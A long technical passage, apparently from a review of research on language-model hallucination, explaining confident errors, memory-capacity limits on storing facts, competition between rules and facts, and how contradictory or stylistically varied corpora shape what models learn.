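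With ρ = 0.9, a model can predict the birthplace of someone it has never encountered with about 90 per cent accuracy. It should be confident in these predictions, even though about one in ten will be wrong. The right and wrong guesses rest on the same evidence, so it is hard to tell them apart by the model's confidence. Wang and colleagues tested several detection methods, including some that read the model's internal activity, and all became much less accurate as ρ increased. Strong correlations also made it harder to teach models to answer "I don't know" about unseen people, and models with a billion parameters did no better than those with 100 million.

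They looked for the same pattern in two post-trained models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, by measuring how often the names in a question and the names in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. When the names appeared together more often, the models rated their own answers as more certain and gave the same answer more consistently across ten attempts. This measure can't isolate misleading associations, because a correct answer also tends to appear in the same articles as the subject of the question.

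Cheang and colleagues separated wrong answers that depend on the subject from those that don't by blocking the attention from the subject's name and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, as with Obama and Chicago, and unassociated otherwise, as with Brenda Johnston and Portland. In LLaMA-3-8B, 16 per cent of the errors were associated, ranging from about 1 per cent for the least popular subjects to 29 per cent for the most popular. The model makes fewer errors about well-known people, but a larger share of those errors comes from something it has learned about them.

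Methods that used the model's internal states or probabilities could usually tell unassociated errors from correct answers. They scored 0.86 to 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but only 0.48 to 0.69 for associated errors. The boundary between the two kinds of error is somewhat arbitrary, since many correct answers must also fall below an average. But the difference in detection fits the idea that these internal signals mostly indicate whether the model is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether its answer is true.

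A model can be confidently wrong even when it can give the right answer. Simhi and colleagues selected questions that a model answered correctly in repeated attempts, then placed them in longer prompts, including one in which a child asked for help with a school project. Some answers became wrong. In the base version of Mistral-7B, the first token of the wrong answer had a probability of at least 0.5 in about 20 per cent of these errors. In the instruction-tuned version, it had a probability of at least 0.9 in about 20 per cent.

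The researchers also checked whether these errors were random by comparing two prompts. For Llama on TriviaQA, the high-probability errors under the two prompts overlapped by 27 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for randomly chosen sets of errors. *HACK* (2025) found that 9 to 43 per cent of errors on facts the models had learned were made with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure. Both studies set their thresholds to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as possible, so the percentages don't estimate how often such errors occur in ordinary use. They do show that confident errors don't always come from missing facts. Another possible cause is confusion between facts that compete for limited storage.

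### After the first wrong token

A model's uncertainty may be visible at only one token. In an example from Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model put a total probability of about 0.50 on tokens that could begin an accepted name for it, including 0.24 on "Saint" and 0.12 on "St". But "Mos", the beginning of "Moscow", had 0.31, more than any one of them, so greedy decoding chose it even though the correct answer had more probability in total.

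Once the model has produced "Mos", it can complete the word with near certainty. Averaging token probabilities over a whole sentence can then hide the earlier uncertainty. If nine tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.31, the geometric mean is 0.88.

Yeom and colleagues found that, across nine instruction-tuned models, 16 to 47 per cent of wrong answers occurred even though the model had given the first tokens of the correct answer a probability of at least 0.2. The share was higher in larger models. In about four-fifths of these cases, the first token fitted the correct answer and the error came later, as when a model wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" is therefore weak evidence that the model could have named Adam Smith. In the remaining cases, the first token was already wrong. The average probability of that wrong token stayed near 0.30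 in base models of all sizes, but rose with size in instruction-tuned models and reached 0.57 in the largest Qwen model.

An early error can also affect later sentences, because the model predicts each token from everything already written. A biography that begins with the wrong birth year may go on to give the wrong age at graduation. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes such errors to false text in the prompt or the answer, which strengthens the model's associations with further false text. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with a false explanation. When asked about their mistakes separately, ChatGPT recognised 67 per cent of its own and GPT-4 recognised 87 per cent. Many of the false explanations therefore came from fitting the earlier answer, not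 from missing knowledge.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how errors follow one another in long answers from post-trained Qwen3 models. A claim was more likely to be unsupported if the previous claim was unsupported too, by a factor that rose from 1.08 in the smallest model to 1.71 in one with 8 billion parameters. Part of this increase reflects a limit on how high the factor could go. In the smallest model, 74 per cent of claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, so the factor couldn't have exceeded 1.35. In the larger model the figure was 29 per cent, which allowed a higher factor. But the difference between the rates after unsupported and supported claims also grew, from about 6 percentage points to about 21.

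Difficult topics could produce the same pattern, since a model that gets one detail of an obscure person's life wrong will probably get others wrong too. Chakrabarti partly allowed for this by looking only at answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, but some parts of a topic can still be harder than others. The models' uncertainty rose at the first unsupported claim and fell by half within a token. Semantic entropy was about 30 per cent lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another, so a detector that relies on it would be more likely to miss them than the first error.

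## When the model has too little room for every fact

A base model has to fit everything it learns from its corpus into a fixed number of parameters. This is another reason it can get a fact wrong even when the fact appears many times in the corpus.

### How much space a fact takes

We can measure this space in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question, which can at best halve the number of possibilities. An arbitrary fact with K equally likely values therefore takes log₂ K bits, so a birthday takes about 8.5. A fact that the model can partly guess takes fewer bits.

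Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models only on invented biographies and found that the amount of information the models stored grew in proportion to their size, according to Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. Guo and Li (2026) later measured a rate close to 2 bits per parameter in small transformers that memorised random strings, and they note in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that this agrees with the earlier result. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could store about 235 million birthdays if it used no capacity for the names or anything else.

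The storage rate can be much lower. When Guo and Li trained only a LoRA adapter on an existing model, the adapter stored between 0.17 and 0.27 bits per trainable parameter. We can therefore use the number of parameters to estimate what a network could hold under good conditions, but not how much it will hold after ordinary training.

Training also doesn't divide the space equally among facts. A birthday takes 8.5 bits to store and saves 8.5 bits of loss each time the corpus states it, which is one bit saved per bit stored. A rule of grammar might take 1,000 bits to store and save a tenth of a bit in each of a million sentences, which is 100 bits saved per bit stored. A birthday would have to appear 100 times to save as much per bit. A network that used its space as well as possible would store the rule first, and would store a birthday that appeared less often only if it still had room.

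Guo and Li add that common training methods discourage a network from memorising details. One example is weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero. These methods help the network to ignore noise in the corpus, but a network with little space may treat a birthday that appears only once much like noise.

### A test for recognising facts

Guo and Li asked what kind of errors an ideal system would make if it had too little memory. They imagine a very large set of plausible claims, of which a small, random share are true. The system is trained on every true claim and stores what it can, and any claim absent from training counts as false. Given any claim, the system returns a confidence between 0 and 1 that it is true. Computer scientists call this a membership test, and the simplest yes-or-no version a filter.

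A filter that accepts every fact but also accepts each false claim with probability ε needs about log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact. We could find such a filter by searching a long list of random procedures, each of which accepts any given claim with probability ε. Each procedure has probability εⁿ of accepting all n facts, so we would expect to try about (1/ε)ⁿ procedures before finding one that does. Recording its place in the list takes about n·log₂(1/ε) bits.

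A false-acceptance rate of 1 per cent therefore requires log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, per fact. Even at that rate, the filter accepts about 3.6 of each person's 364 wrong dates along with the right one.

Guo and Li's main theorem covers any way of scoring claims. Let μ_K be the distribution of the scores that the system gives to facts, and μ_N the distribution of the scores it gives to false claims. When facts are a tiny share of all claims, the minimum memory per fact is the smallest possible value of

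KL(μ_K‖μ_N) = Σ μ_K(x)·log₂(μ_K(x)/μ_N(x)),

where the sum runs over the scores x. The minimum is over all pairs of distributions that keep the errors within chosen limits. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how hard it is to mistake one distribution for the other. If facts and false claims get the same scores, it is zero and the system needs no memory. For the filter, facts always score 1 and false claims score 1 with probability ε, so the sum has a single term, log₂(1/ε).

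The theorem describes the limit in which the ratio of false claims to facts grows without bound. For a finite set of claims, the proof gives the exact memory needed per fact as the mutual information between whether a claim is true and whether the filter accepts it (how many bits one reveals about the other), divided by the share of claims that are true. The table applies both formulas to birthdays. The last column assumes that a model answers by picking one of the accepted dates at random.

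| Wrong dates accepted | Bits per fact in the limit | Bits per fact with 364 wrong dates each | Wrong dates accepted per person | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 3.3 | 36.4 | 97% |
| 1% | 6.6 | 6.5 | 3.6 | 73% |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 8.8 | 0.4 | 16% |
| None | unlimited | 10.0 | 0 | 0% |

Guo and Li conclude that no system with limited memory can reject every false claim and still accept some true ones. The last row shows that this depends on how many false claims there are, since ten bits per person would be enough to recognise birthdays perfectly. The conclusion applies better to claims with almost endless false versions, such as references to books and legal cases.

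### Why some errors are as confident as facts

Guo and Li prove that a system short of memory should give all facts the same high confidence x\* if its errors are measured by log-loss, which is −ln x for a true claim with confidence x and −ln(1 − x) for a false one. The optimal system gives most false claims a confidence of 0, but gives a fraction q\* of them exactly x\*. It needs log₂(1/q\*) bits of memory per fact. Hedging by giving doubtful claims a confidence of, say, 0.3 would waste memory.

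With 6.6 bits per fact, for example, an optimal system that gives every fact a confidence of 0.9 also gives the same confidence to 1 per cent of the false claims. It gives the other 99 per cent a confidence of zero.

A system saves memory only when it doesn't have to tell a false claim from a fact. Giving a false claim a confidence of 0.3 adds to the loss, but it saves no memory if no fact has that score. The system does better to give the false claims it can't avoid accepting the same score as the facts. Someone who sees only the scores then can't remove these errors with a stricter threshold, because any threshold that rejects them also rejects every fact.

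The result depends on how we count errors. Log-loss discourages forgetting because it heavily penalises a confidence near 0 in a true claim. If we count only yes-or-no mistakes, forgetting some facts can also save memory. By Guo and Li's formula, a filter that misses 10 per cent of the facts and accepts 1 per cent of false claims needs 5.5 bits per fact. With the same memory, a filter that misses no facts would accept 2.2 per cent of false claims. Developers can therefore reduce a model's false statements by letting it forget more facts, but changing the threshold for accepting claims doesn't give the model more memory.

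### Random strings and book numbers

Guo and Li first tested the theory on two-layer transformers with about 9,000, 15,000 and 33,000 parameters. The facts were 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Each training step used all the facts and an equal number of new random strings, which the model had to reject. The researchers varied how heavily errors on the facts counted.

The models gave many false strings scores near 0, but a visible share got the same high scores as the facts. The score distributions implied about 12 per cent more memory than the theoretical minimum for the same errors. When errors on facts counted more, the models recalled facts better but accepted many more false strings. The results matched the theory less closely when those errors counted little, because the scores for facts and false strings then spread out instead of forming sharp peaks.

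In a variant where about one string in 330 was true, the measured information was 1.8 bits per fact. Even an ideal test with that much memory would accept 29 per cent of the false strings. These networks therefore had much less memory per fact than a filter with a 1 per cent error rate needs.

The second set of experiments used LoRA adapters on Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with two billion parameters. In some runs the facts were 10,000 random 13-digit numbers, and in others they were 10,000 real ISBNs, which identify books. To make false ISBNs plausible, the researchers kept the first four digits of a real one, randomised the next eight and recalculated the check digit. The information measured in the twelve runs was 14 to 22 per cent above the minimum, with no clear difference between ISBNs and random numbers. The pretrained model learned faster than a new one, but knowing the general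 form of an ISBN did not help it recognise which ones were real.

### How this differs from missing facts

In the missing-mass account, a model makes errors about facts that its corpus never stated, and it spreads its probability thinly over the possible answers. In Guo and Li's account, the system has seen every fact that counts as true, yet it still accepts some false claims with full confidence. Adding documents that state the missing facts fixes the first kind of error but can make the second kind worse, because the same memory then has to cover more facts.

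Guo and Li's result assumes that the model has limited memory, that the facts are chosen at random, and that false claims vastly outnumber them. Unlike the missing-mass bounds, it does not require the model to be calibrated or any truths to be missing from the training data.

The accounts also have different consequences for abstention. A model with unlimited memory could answer only the questions whose answers it had seen. For a model with limited memory, recognising those questions is itself a membership test. Suppose a system accepts only 0.1 per cent of false claims, and we ask it about people whose birthdays it has not learned, counting all 365 dates as false. For 69 per cent of these people, the system rejects every date and can abstain. For 25 per cent, it accepts exactly one date, and a model that relied on this test would state that date as confidently as a birthday it had learned.

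A membership test is only a partial model of text generation, though. Guo and Li trained their networks on labelled false claims, while a base model is trained only on text that people wrote. The scores in a membership test also don't have to add up to 1. If a language model assigns equal probability to the right date and three wrong ones, each gets at most 0.25, so repeated sampling would reveal the uncertainty.

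The test also doesn't account for each person having exactly one birthday. A model that uses this constraint can store the date in 8.5 bits and never answer wrongly about that person, whereas recognising the date among independent claims takes 10.0 bits. The theory is therefore best at explaining why a model fails to detect that it lacks a fact. We need a theory of questions and answers to find out how often a model wrongly answers questions that appeared in its training data.

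The detection studies suggest that many natural errors differ in kind from those in the theorem. Cheang and colleagues could usually tell errors about unfamiliar people from correct answers by looking at a model's internal states or probabilities. This is compatible with Guo and Li's result, which concerns a single confidence score in an optimal system, but it shows that real models often contain signs of uncertainty that such a system would lack.

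### Questions the model has seen

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, give such a theory. There are N questions, each with K equally likely answers. A model sees the answers to M of them and can keep B bits. On a question drawn at random,

error rate ≥ (M/N)·δ\*(B/M) + (1 − M/N)·(1 − 1/K).

The second part is the familiar cost of guessing on unseen questions. The first part concerns questions the model has seen. Here δ\*(r) is the lowest error rate D that a model can reach with r bits per answer, which Shannon's theory of lossy compression gives as the solution of

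r = log₂ K + D·log₂ D + (1 − D)·log₂(1 − D) − D·log₂(K − 1).

When B/M is at least log₂ K, the model can store every answer exactly and δ\* is zero. Below that threshold, it must get some answers wrong even though it has seen them.

For birthdays the threshold is 8.5 bits per person. With half that memory, a model will get at least 39 per cent of answers about people in the training data wrong. Storing half the birthdays exactly and guessing the rest would give about 50 per cent wrong, so an ideal code can do better by storing everyone's birthday imperfectly. With 6.6 bits per person, the minimum error rate is 15 per cent. A filter uses memory less efficiently for answering questions. With about the same 6.6 bits, a model that picked among the dates accepted by a filter that lets through 1 per cent of wrong dates would be wrong 73 per cent of the time.

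The bound is optimistic because it leaves out the bits needed to record whose birthdays were in the training data. If the data covered 10,000 people out of a million plausible names, recording which ones would take another 8.1 bits per person, nearly as many as the birthdays themselves.

### Overloading an adapter

Wang, Xu and Guo tested these ideas by teaching existing models invented facts that linked a random name to a digit from 0 to 9. Each fact takes 3.3 bits to store, and guessing gives an error rate of 90 per cent. They trained LoRA adapters of different ranks on the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. The number of trainable parameters is proportional to the rank, so rank 64 has 16 times as many as rank 4. The table gives the error rates on the training facts. The figures in brackets estimate how many facts the model had learned, assuming that it guessed the rest.

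| Facts in training | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5% (480) | 3% (490) | 2% (500) |
| 2,048 | 12% (1,780) | 5% (1,940) | 3% (1,980) |
| 8,192 | 70% (1,780) | 38% (4,710) | 11% (7,240) |
| 28,672 | 88% (510) | 86% (1,210) | 71% (5,990) |

Adapters made more errors with more facts, though larger adapters could take more facts before errors rose. The number of facts the rank-4 adapter learned levelled off between 2,048 and 8,192 facts, but with 28,672 it fell to less than a third of that level. An adapter with a fixed store that kept whatever fitted would have stayed level.

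Limited space alone doesn't explain this drop. The rank-4 adapter must have stored at least 5,000 bits to do as well as it did on 2,048 facts. An ideal code that spread those 5,000 bits over 28,672 facts would have an error rate of about 73 per cent, but the researchers measured 88 per cent. The facts may have interfered with one another in training, or training may have stopped before the adapter made the best use of its space. Wang and colleagues treat the rank as a rough stand-in for memory and don't claim that the models follow the ideal curve.

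The wording of the question also mattered. A version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters, trained on 2,048 facts, gave wrong answers to 5 per cent of direct questions and 20 to 24 per cent of reworded ones. A model can therefore store a fact well enough to answer one wording of a question but not another.

In another test, each basic fact determined the answers to ten questions. With 8,192 questions, the error rate was 9 per cent when the answers came from 820 basic facts and 45 per cent when every answer was independent. Rules can therefore save a lot of space. But with 28,672 questions from 2,868 basic facts, the error rate was 56 per cent, higher than for 8,192 independent facts. If only the basic facts took up room, the error rate should have been lower, so working out the derived answers must also have used some of the adapter's capacity.

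### Rules and facts in the same budget

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) separate these demands mathematically in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*. They show that the information a model stores about its training data is the sum of three quantities: information about general rules, information about arbitrary facts once the rules are given, and information about which true statements happened to be in the training set. The third doesn't help the model distinguish true claims from false ones.

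For a model that recognises every arbitrary fact, the share of false claims it also accepts is at least

2^(−(C − C_rule − C_sample)/n),

where C is the total memory in bits, n the number of arbitrary facts, and C_rule and C_sample the least that the model must spend on rules and on remembering its sample. Suppose a model has 100,000 bits for 10,000 facts. With 10 bits per fact, it could keep false acceptances down to 0.1 per cent. If rules took 40,000 of those bits, the limit would rise to 1.6 per cent.

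The accompanying experiments are closer to pretraining than Guo and Li's, because the models saw only true statements and learned by next-token prediction. Xu and colleagues trained transformers with 0.66 to 18.4 million parameters from scratch on three-token statements, such as "Alice, father, Bob". Other statements followed from these by rules. For example, if Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, then Carol is Alice's grandmother. The researchers kept the same 24,704 arbitrary facts in the main training sets and varied the number of derived statements or the number of rules.

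Models that had to learn 6,400 rules generally accepted more false versions of the arbitrary facts than models of the same size that had to learn 16 or 256, although the number of training statements was the same. Larger models could learn both the rules and the facts. Adding derived statements didn't always help the smaller models, which usually did best with an intermediate share of them.

The researchers counted a false statement as accepted if its probability was at least as high as that of the least probable true statement. This is a strict standard, since one badly learned fact lowers the threshold for every false statement. The experiments therefore support the idea that rules and facts compete, but they don't measure how often such a model would state a falsehood when generating text.

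Guo and Li also describe an experiment by Pan and colleagues (2025) that links a model's storage to how often facts appear in training, using 400,000 artificial profiles with varied wording. A model with about 253 million parameters reached roughly 40 per cent accuracy on people who appeared four times in training, while one with 7.2 million got almost all of them wrong. The errors were grammatical profiles with false details, as we would expect from a model that had used its limited space to learn the form of a profile before its content.

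### When a small change in the mixture switches learning on

If a model always stores whatever reduces loss the most, a small change in the corpus can have a large effect. Gu and colleagues compare training to packing a bag of limited size by choosing the items with the highest value for the space they take. They mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text and varied the share of biographies, which they call the mixing ratio.

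Let r be this ratio and N the number of biographies, all equally frequent. Storing one more bit about a biography lowers the average loss by an amount proportional to r/N. Storing one more bit about web text lowers it by an amount proportional to 1 − r, but each further bit helps less than the one before. As long as the next bit about web text lowers the loss more, the model does best to store nothing about the biographies. Once r is high enough that a bit about a biography lowers the loss more, many biographies become worth storing at once, because they are all equally valuable. A larger model reaches this point at a lower r because it has already stored the most useful patterns in the web text.

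Gu and colleagues found such a switch when they trained models with 70 million parameters on a mix of web text and 320,000 biographies. Accuracy on the biographies stayed near zero as their share of the mix rose from 10 to 25 per cent, and began to climb steadily only above 30 per cent. For models with 410 million parameters, trained with 1.28 million biographies, accuracy was near zero when biographies made up 30 per cent of the mix and reached 80 per cent when they made up 40 per cent. They found a similar pattern in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

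Longer training made little difference below the threshold. At a share of 20 per cent, accuracy was still near zero after the smaller model had seen each biography about 3,000 times and the larger one about 200 times. Yet the 70-million-parameter model could learn most of the biographies when their share was higher, so it had enough room for them but was using it for other text.

The same thing happened with a rule. In a mathematics corpus, the researchers replaced every document containing the word "slope" with examples of calculating the slope between two points, then mixed the corpus with web text. Models learned the calculation only when they were above a certain size or the corpus made up more than a certain share of the mixture. A rule that applies to little of the training text can therefore go unlearned, just as a rare fact can, if the model's limited capacity goes to patterns that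 reduce its prediction error more.

The switch is probably less abrupt in natural text. Gu and colleagues' biographies were all equally frequent, so they all became worth storing at nearly the same point. Facts in a real corpus differ widely in frequency, so they would reach their thresholds at different points, and accuracy would rise gradually, as it did in the studies of rare facts. But the low shares are realistic, since less than 0.1 per cent of the tokens in OLMo 2's pretraining data came from Wikipedia. Whether a model will learn a fact therefore depends on the model's size and on how much it could gain by storing something else, as well as on how often the corpus states the fact.

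## When the corpus gives contradictory answers

Even when a model has the capacity to store a fact and its corpus states that fact often, the model may get it wrong because other pages contradict it. Even edited text contains such conflicts. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) presents a dataset of contradictions found in the English Wikipedia.

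### Matching the proportions

Suppose that many texts answer the same question, that a share fᵢ of them gives answer i, and that nothing else in a text hints at which answer will follow. If a model gives answer i a probability of qᵢ, its average loss is

L = −(f₁ log q₁ + f₂ log q₂ + …).

Moving a tiny probability ε from answer j to answer i changes the loss by ε·(fⱼ/qⱼ − fᵢ/qᵢ). At the minimum, no such move lowers the loss, so the ratio fᵢ/qᵢ must be the same for every answer. Since the shares f and the probabilities q each add up to 1, the ratio is 1 and qᵢ = fᵢ. The best predictor therefore reproduces the proportions in its corpus, whether or not the majority is right.

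Suppose that half of the texts about a battle give the correct year and the other half give one of ten wrong years by mistake, spread evenly among them. The model gives the correct year a probability of 0.5 and each wrong year 0.05. Half of its sampled answers are wrong, but greedy decoding always gives the correct year. If all the mistaken writers had copied the same wrong year, both years would have a probability of 0.5, and greedy decoding would be no more likely to pick the correct year than the wrong one.

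Lowering the temperature has a similar effect to greedy decoding. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the true year has probability 0.5 and ten wrong years have 0.05 each, setting T = 0.5 raises the true year's probability to 0.5²/(0.5² + 10 × 0.05²), or about 0.91, but if a single wrong year has the other 0.5, the true year's probability stays at 0.5.

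| Texts in the corpus | Wrong when sampled | Wrong at T = 0.5 | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% right, ten different errors | 50% | 9% | right |
| 50% right, one shared error | 50% | 50% | a tie |
| 20% right, ten different errors | 80% | 62% | right |
| 40% right, one shared error | 60% | 69% | wrong |

*Transcendence* (2024) shows how a model can in this way outperform the experts whose work it was trained on. Lower sampling temperatures improved results in chess and on questions about Wikipedia passages. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds that the experts' errors must be uncorrelated, which they aren't when writers copy from one another.

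### Random and coherent errors

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested how closely trained networks follow the proportions. Krestnikov generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, and included each one twice in the corpus, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus, the errors were random. In another, they were coherent, because all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. He trained transformers with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters from scratch on each corpus.

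Researchers often measure a model's preference by checking whether it gives the correct solution more probability than one wrong solution. The percentage of such comparisons that the correct solution wins is the pair accuracy. It is misleading when errors vary, because a model that gives the truth 0.5 and each of ten errors 0.05 wins every comparison just by matching the proportions. Krestnikov instead listed every wrong solution that his program could have generated for a problem (12 on average) and calculated

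share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(false₁) + P(false₂) + …).

Half of the solutions in the corpus are correct, so a model that matches the corpus's proportions gives a correct solution 50 per cent of the time, however many forms the errors take.

| Parameters | Random errors: pair accuracy | Random errors: correct share | Coherent errors: correct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
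| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

With random errors, the largest of these models gave the correct solution at a rate nine percentage points above its share of the corpus. With coherent errors, no model favoured the correct solution. The shares in the last column are below 50 per cent mainly because the false rules produced slightly shorter solutions, and models tend to assign more probability to shorter texts. For solutions of equal length, the shares ranged from 46.7 to 49.3 per cent.

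A model that is poor at arithmetic spreads probability over wrong solutions it has never seen, so the low shares for small models with random errors don't mean that these models preferred the errors. Even after training on a related corpus without errors, the smallest model had a correct share of 64 per cent, compared with 99.7 per cent for the largest. On a second corpus, in which each problem came with either a correct or a wrong solution, the three larger models had correct shares of between 57.6 and 59.4 per cent with random errors.

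The real preference for correct solutions may be smaller than nine points, because the measure ignores wrong solutions that the program couldn't have generated. A model that gave 50 per cent of its probability to the correct solution, 35 per cent to the listed errors and 15 per cent to other wrong solutions would also have a share of 59 per cent, even though it had only matched the corpus's equal split of right and wrong solutions.

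Krestnikov then made varied errors predictable. Each wrong product was the right one plus one of ten offsets, determined by the last digit of one number in the problem. On new problems, models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters gave the correct solution a share of 43 to 45 per cent, compared with 54 to 57 per cent when the errors were unpredictable and about 50 per cent when they followed a single false rule.

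A model with 474 million parameters still favoured the correct solution over the predictable error selected by the digit, giving it 65 per cent of the probability divided between the two. The correct solution's overall share fell below half because the model also gave probability to other errors on the list. The model may have learned the selection rule only partly, or it may have become less certain about the multiplication itself. Krestnikov's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

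When coherent errors outnumbered correct solutions, the model mostly followed the majority. It favoured the false version in 72 per cent of pairwise comparisons when 60 per cent of the solutions were false, and in 90 per cent when 80 per cent were false. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because there is only one false version. A model that matched the proportions perfectly would favour the false version in every comparison once it was in the majority, so this model followed them imperfectly. Krestnikov ran this test only on the smallest model, which has 3.5 million parameters.

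Whether errors are random or coherent also affects the answers a model generates. With equal numbers of right and wrong solutions in training, the 86-million-parameter model solved 53 per cent of test problems by greedy decoding when the errors were random and 36 per cent when they were coherent. Part of this gap could arise because random errors split the probability of a false answer among many alternatives, as in the example of the battle.

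### The withdrawn claim about compression

Krestnikov originally argued that training favours the truth because the truth compresses better. Minimising cross-entropy amounts to finding the shortest code for a text. A code can describe a correct rule briefly and apply it to every problem, but it has to record random errors one at a time. If this explained the preference, false rules with longer descriptions should also lose more probability.

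His first version only appeared to support this. When he increased the number of competing false rules from one to two, pair accuracy rose from 47 to 79 per cent, but the correct share barely changed (47.9 and 47.8 per cent). The second rule divided the false probability between two solutions, which raised pair accuracy by making each false solution less probable, without making the correct one more probable.

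In another experiment, he used one false rule and increased the number of constants in it from 1 to 64. In the model with 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share rose from 56 to 72 per cent when measured against the single error in the corpus, but fell from 56 to 51 per cent when measured against every error the rule could have produced. The model had not fully learned the longer rule, so it spread the probability it gave to errors over several possible ones. Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that the preference grows with the length of the false rule's description. He still uses compression to interpret the results, but no longer presents it as a mechanism he has measured.

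A consistent falsehood can do as well as the truth, but it doesn't always. The version with one constant is a coherent false rule, yet the correct solution kept a share of 56 per cent in the largest model and 63 per cent in the smallest. This result remains unexplained. It may matter that the rule changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct, but Krestnikov has not tested this.

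Krestnikov is the sole author and lists no institution, and his largest model is far smaller than those in commercial use. The results for models above a billion parameters come from at most two training runs each. Nearly all the evidence concerns formal mathematics, though he also tested Wikipedia paragraphs in which a fixed mapping replaced names, so that every "France" became "Japan". The true version won 46 to 49 per cent of comparisons, which again shows no preference for it. He couldn't properly measure the effect of random replacements because there were too many possible false versions to list.

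### Style and spelling

Natural text usually offers more clues than Krestnikov's problems. Suppose half of the texts about a question are newspaper articles, of which 90 per cent are right, and half are forum posts, of which 10 per cent are right, so that each answer appears equally often overall. A model that ignores the style has a loss of 0.69 on the answer, while one that uses it has a loss of 0.33. Reducing the loss therefore trains the model to give the right answer after an opening that resembles a newspaper article and the wrong one after an opening that resembles a forum post.

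Style can also affect which fact a model learns. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote ten biographies of each, five in one style with one set of details and five in another style with different details. After fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B on these biographies, they measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to one version than the other in short test sentences.

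The newspaper-style version won 64 per cent of the time against the novel-style version and 61 per cent against the social media version. Scientific reports did about as well as newspapers. Correctly spelled texts won 60 per cent of the time against misspelled ones. Newspapers still won against novels (65 per cent) when the test sentences were written like a novel, so the model wasn't simply matching their style.

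These figures are averages over five kinds of detail. The models favoured the newspaper version over the novel version for 80 per cent of birth dates but only 55 per cent of employers. The preference for newspapers over social media appeared in English and Chinese models and was stronger in larger Pythia models.

Li and colleagues suggest that models learn which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they attributed the conflicting biographies to invented newspapers. For some people, they added neutral biographies, most of which agreed with one group of newspapers. The model then also favoured that group's version for people who had no neutral biographies. It did so even when the groups differed only in whether the newspapers' volume numbers were above or below 1,000.

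The model also learned more quickly from newspaper and scientific styles when no facts conflicted, so ease of learning could explain part of the original preference. But the preference for newspapers disappeared when neutral biographies agreed equally often with the newspaper and novel versions, and it reversed when they agreed nine times as often with the novels. This is good evidence that agreement with other texts affects the preference during fine-tuning. The researchers did not test whether such agreement creates the preference during pretraining, because the experiment would have been too expensive.

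*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tests a related preference by putting conflicting claims and their sources in the prompt. Across models, claims attributed to governments ranked above those attributed to newspapers, and both ranked above claims from individuals and social media users. Models also favoured more popular sources. These results show how models use a source named in the prompt, but not how much weight that source had when the models learned a fact.

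### Who seems to be writing

A text can suggest that its author is reliable without naming them. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that models form "personas", groups of authors who write in similar ways and tend to be right about the same things. A model that recognises a truthful persona in a prompt can continue with true statements, even on topics that the prompt's author has never discussed.

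The researchers tested this idea on Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A simple classifier, given only the model's internal activity as it processed a question, predicted whether the answer would be true better than chance, though not reliably. Fine-tuning Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions raised the share of true answers to other questions from 39 to 74 per cent, while fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10 per cent. Those other questions tested different facts, so the model must have learned something more general from the examples.

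The researchers note that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so the model may have learned to exploit that pattern rather than to be truthful in general. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54 to 59 per cent, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31 per cent. There is therefore better evidence that false answers generalise to other questions than that true answers do.

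Joshi and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on equations by invented authors. Each equation began with a marker for its author, and each operator had a true and a false meaning. If an operator's true meaning was addition and its false meaning was subtraction, for example, applying it to 3 and 2 had a true answer of 5 and a false answer of 1. When some authors in the corpus were reliable on all four operators, the model gave true answers on the fourth operator for an author it had seen use only the other three, and use them reliably. It did not generalise this way when different authors were reliable on different operators. Linear classifiers could recover both the true and the false answer from the model's activity, whichever author the equation named. This suggests that the model calculated both answers and used the author to choose between them.

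In these equations the author's marker was always visible, but a reader of ordinary text has to infer what kind of author wrote it. Even one statement can provide a lot of evidence. Suppose half of all authors are right 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent. If an author's first statement is false, the chance that the author is unreliable rises from 50 to 90 per cent, and the chance that the next statement is also false rises from 50 to 82 per cent. A model that can tell true statements from false ones can therefore predict such text better.

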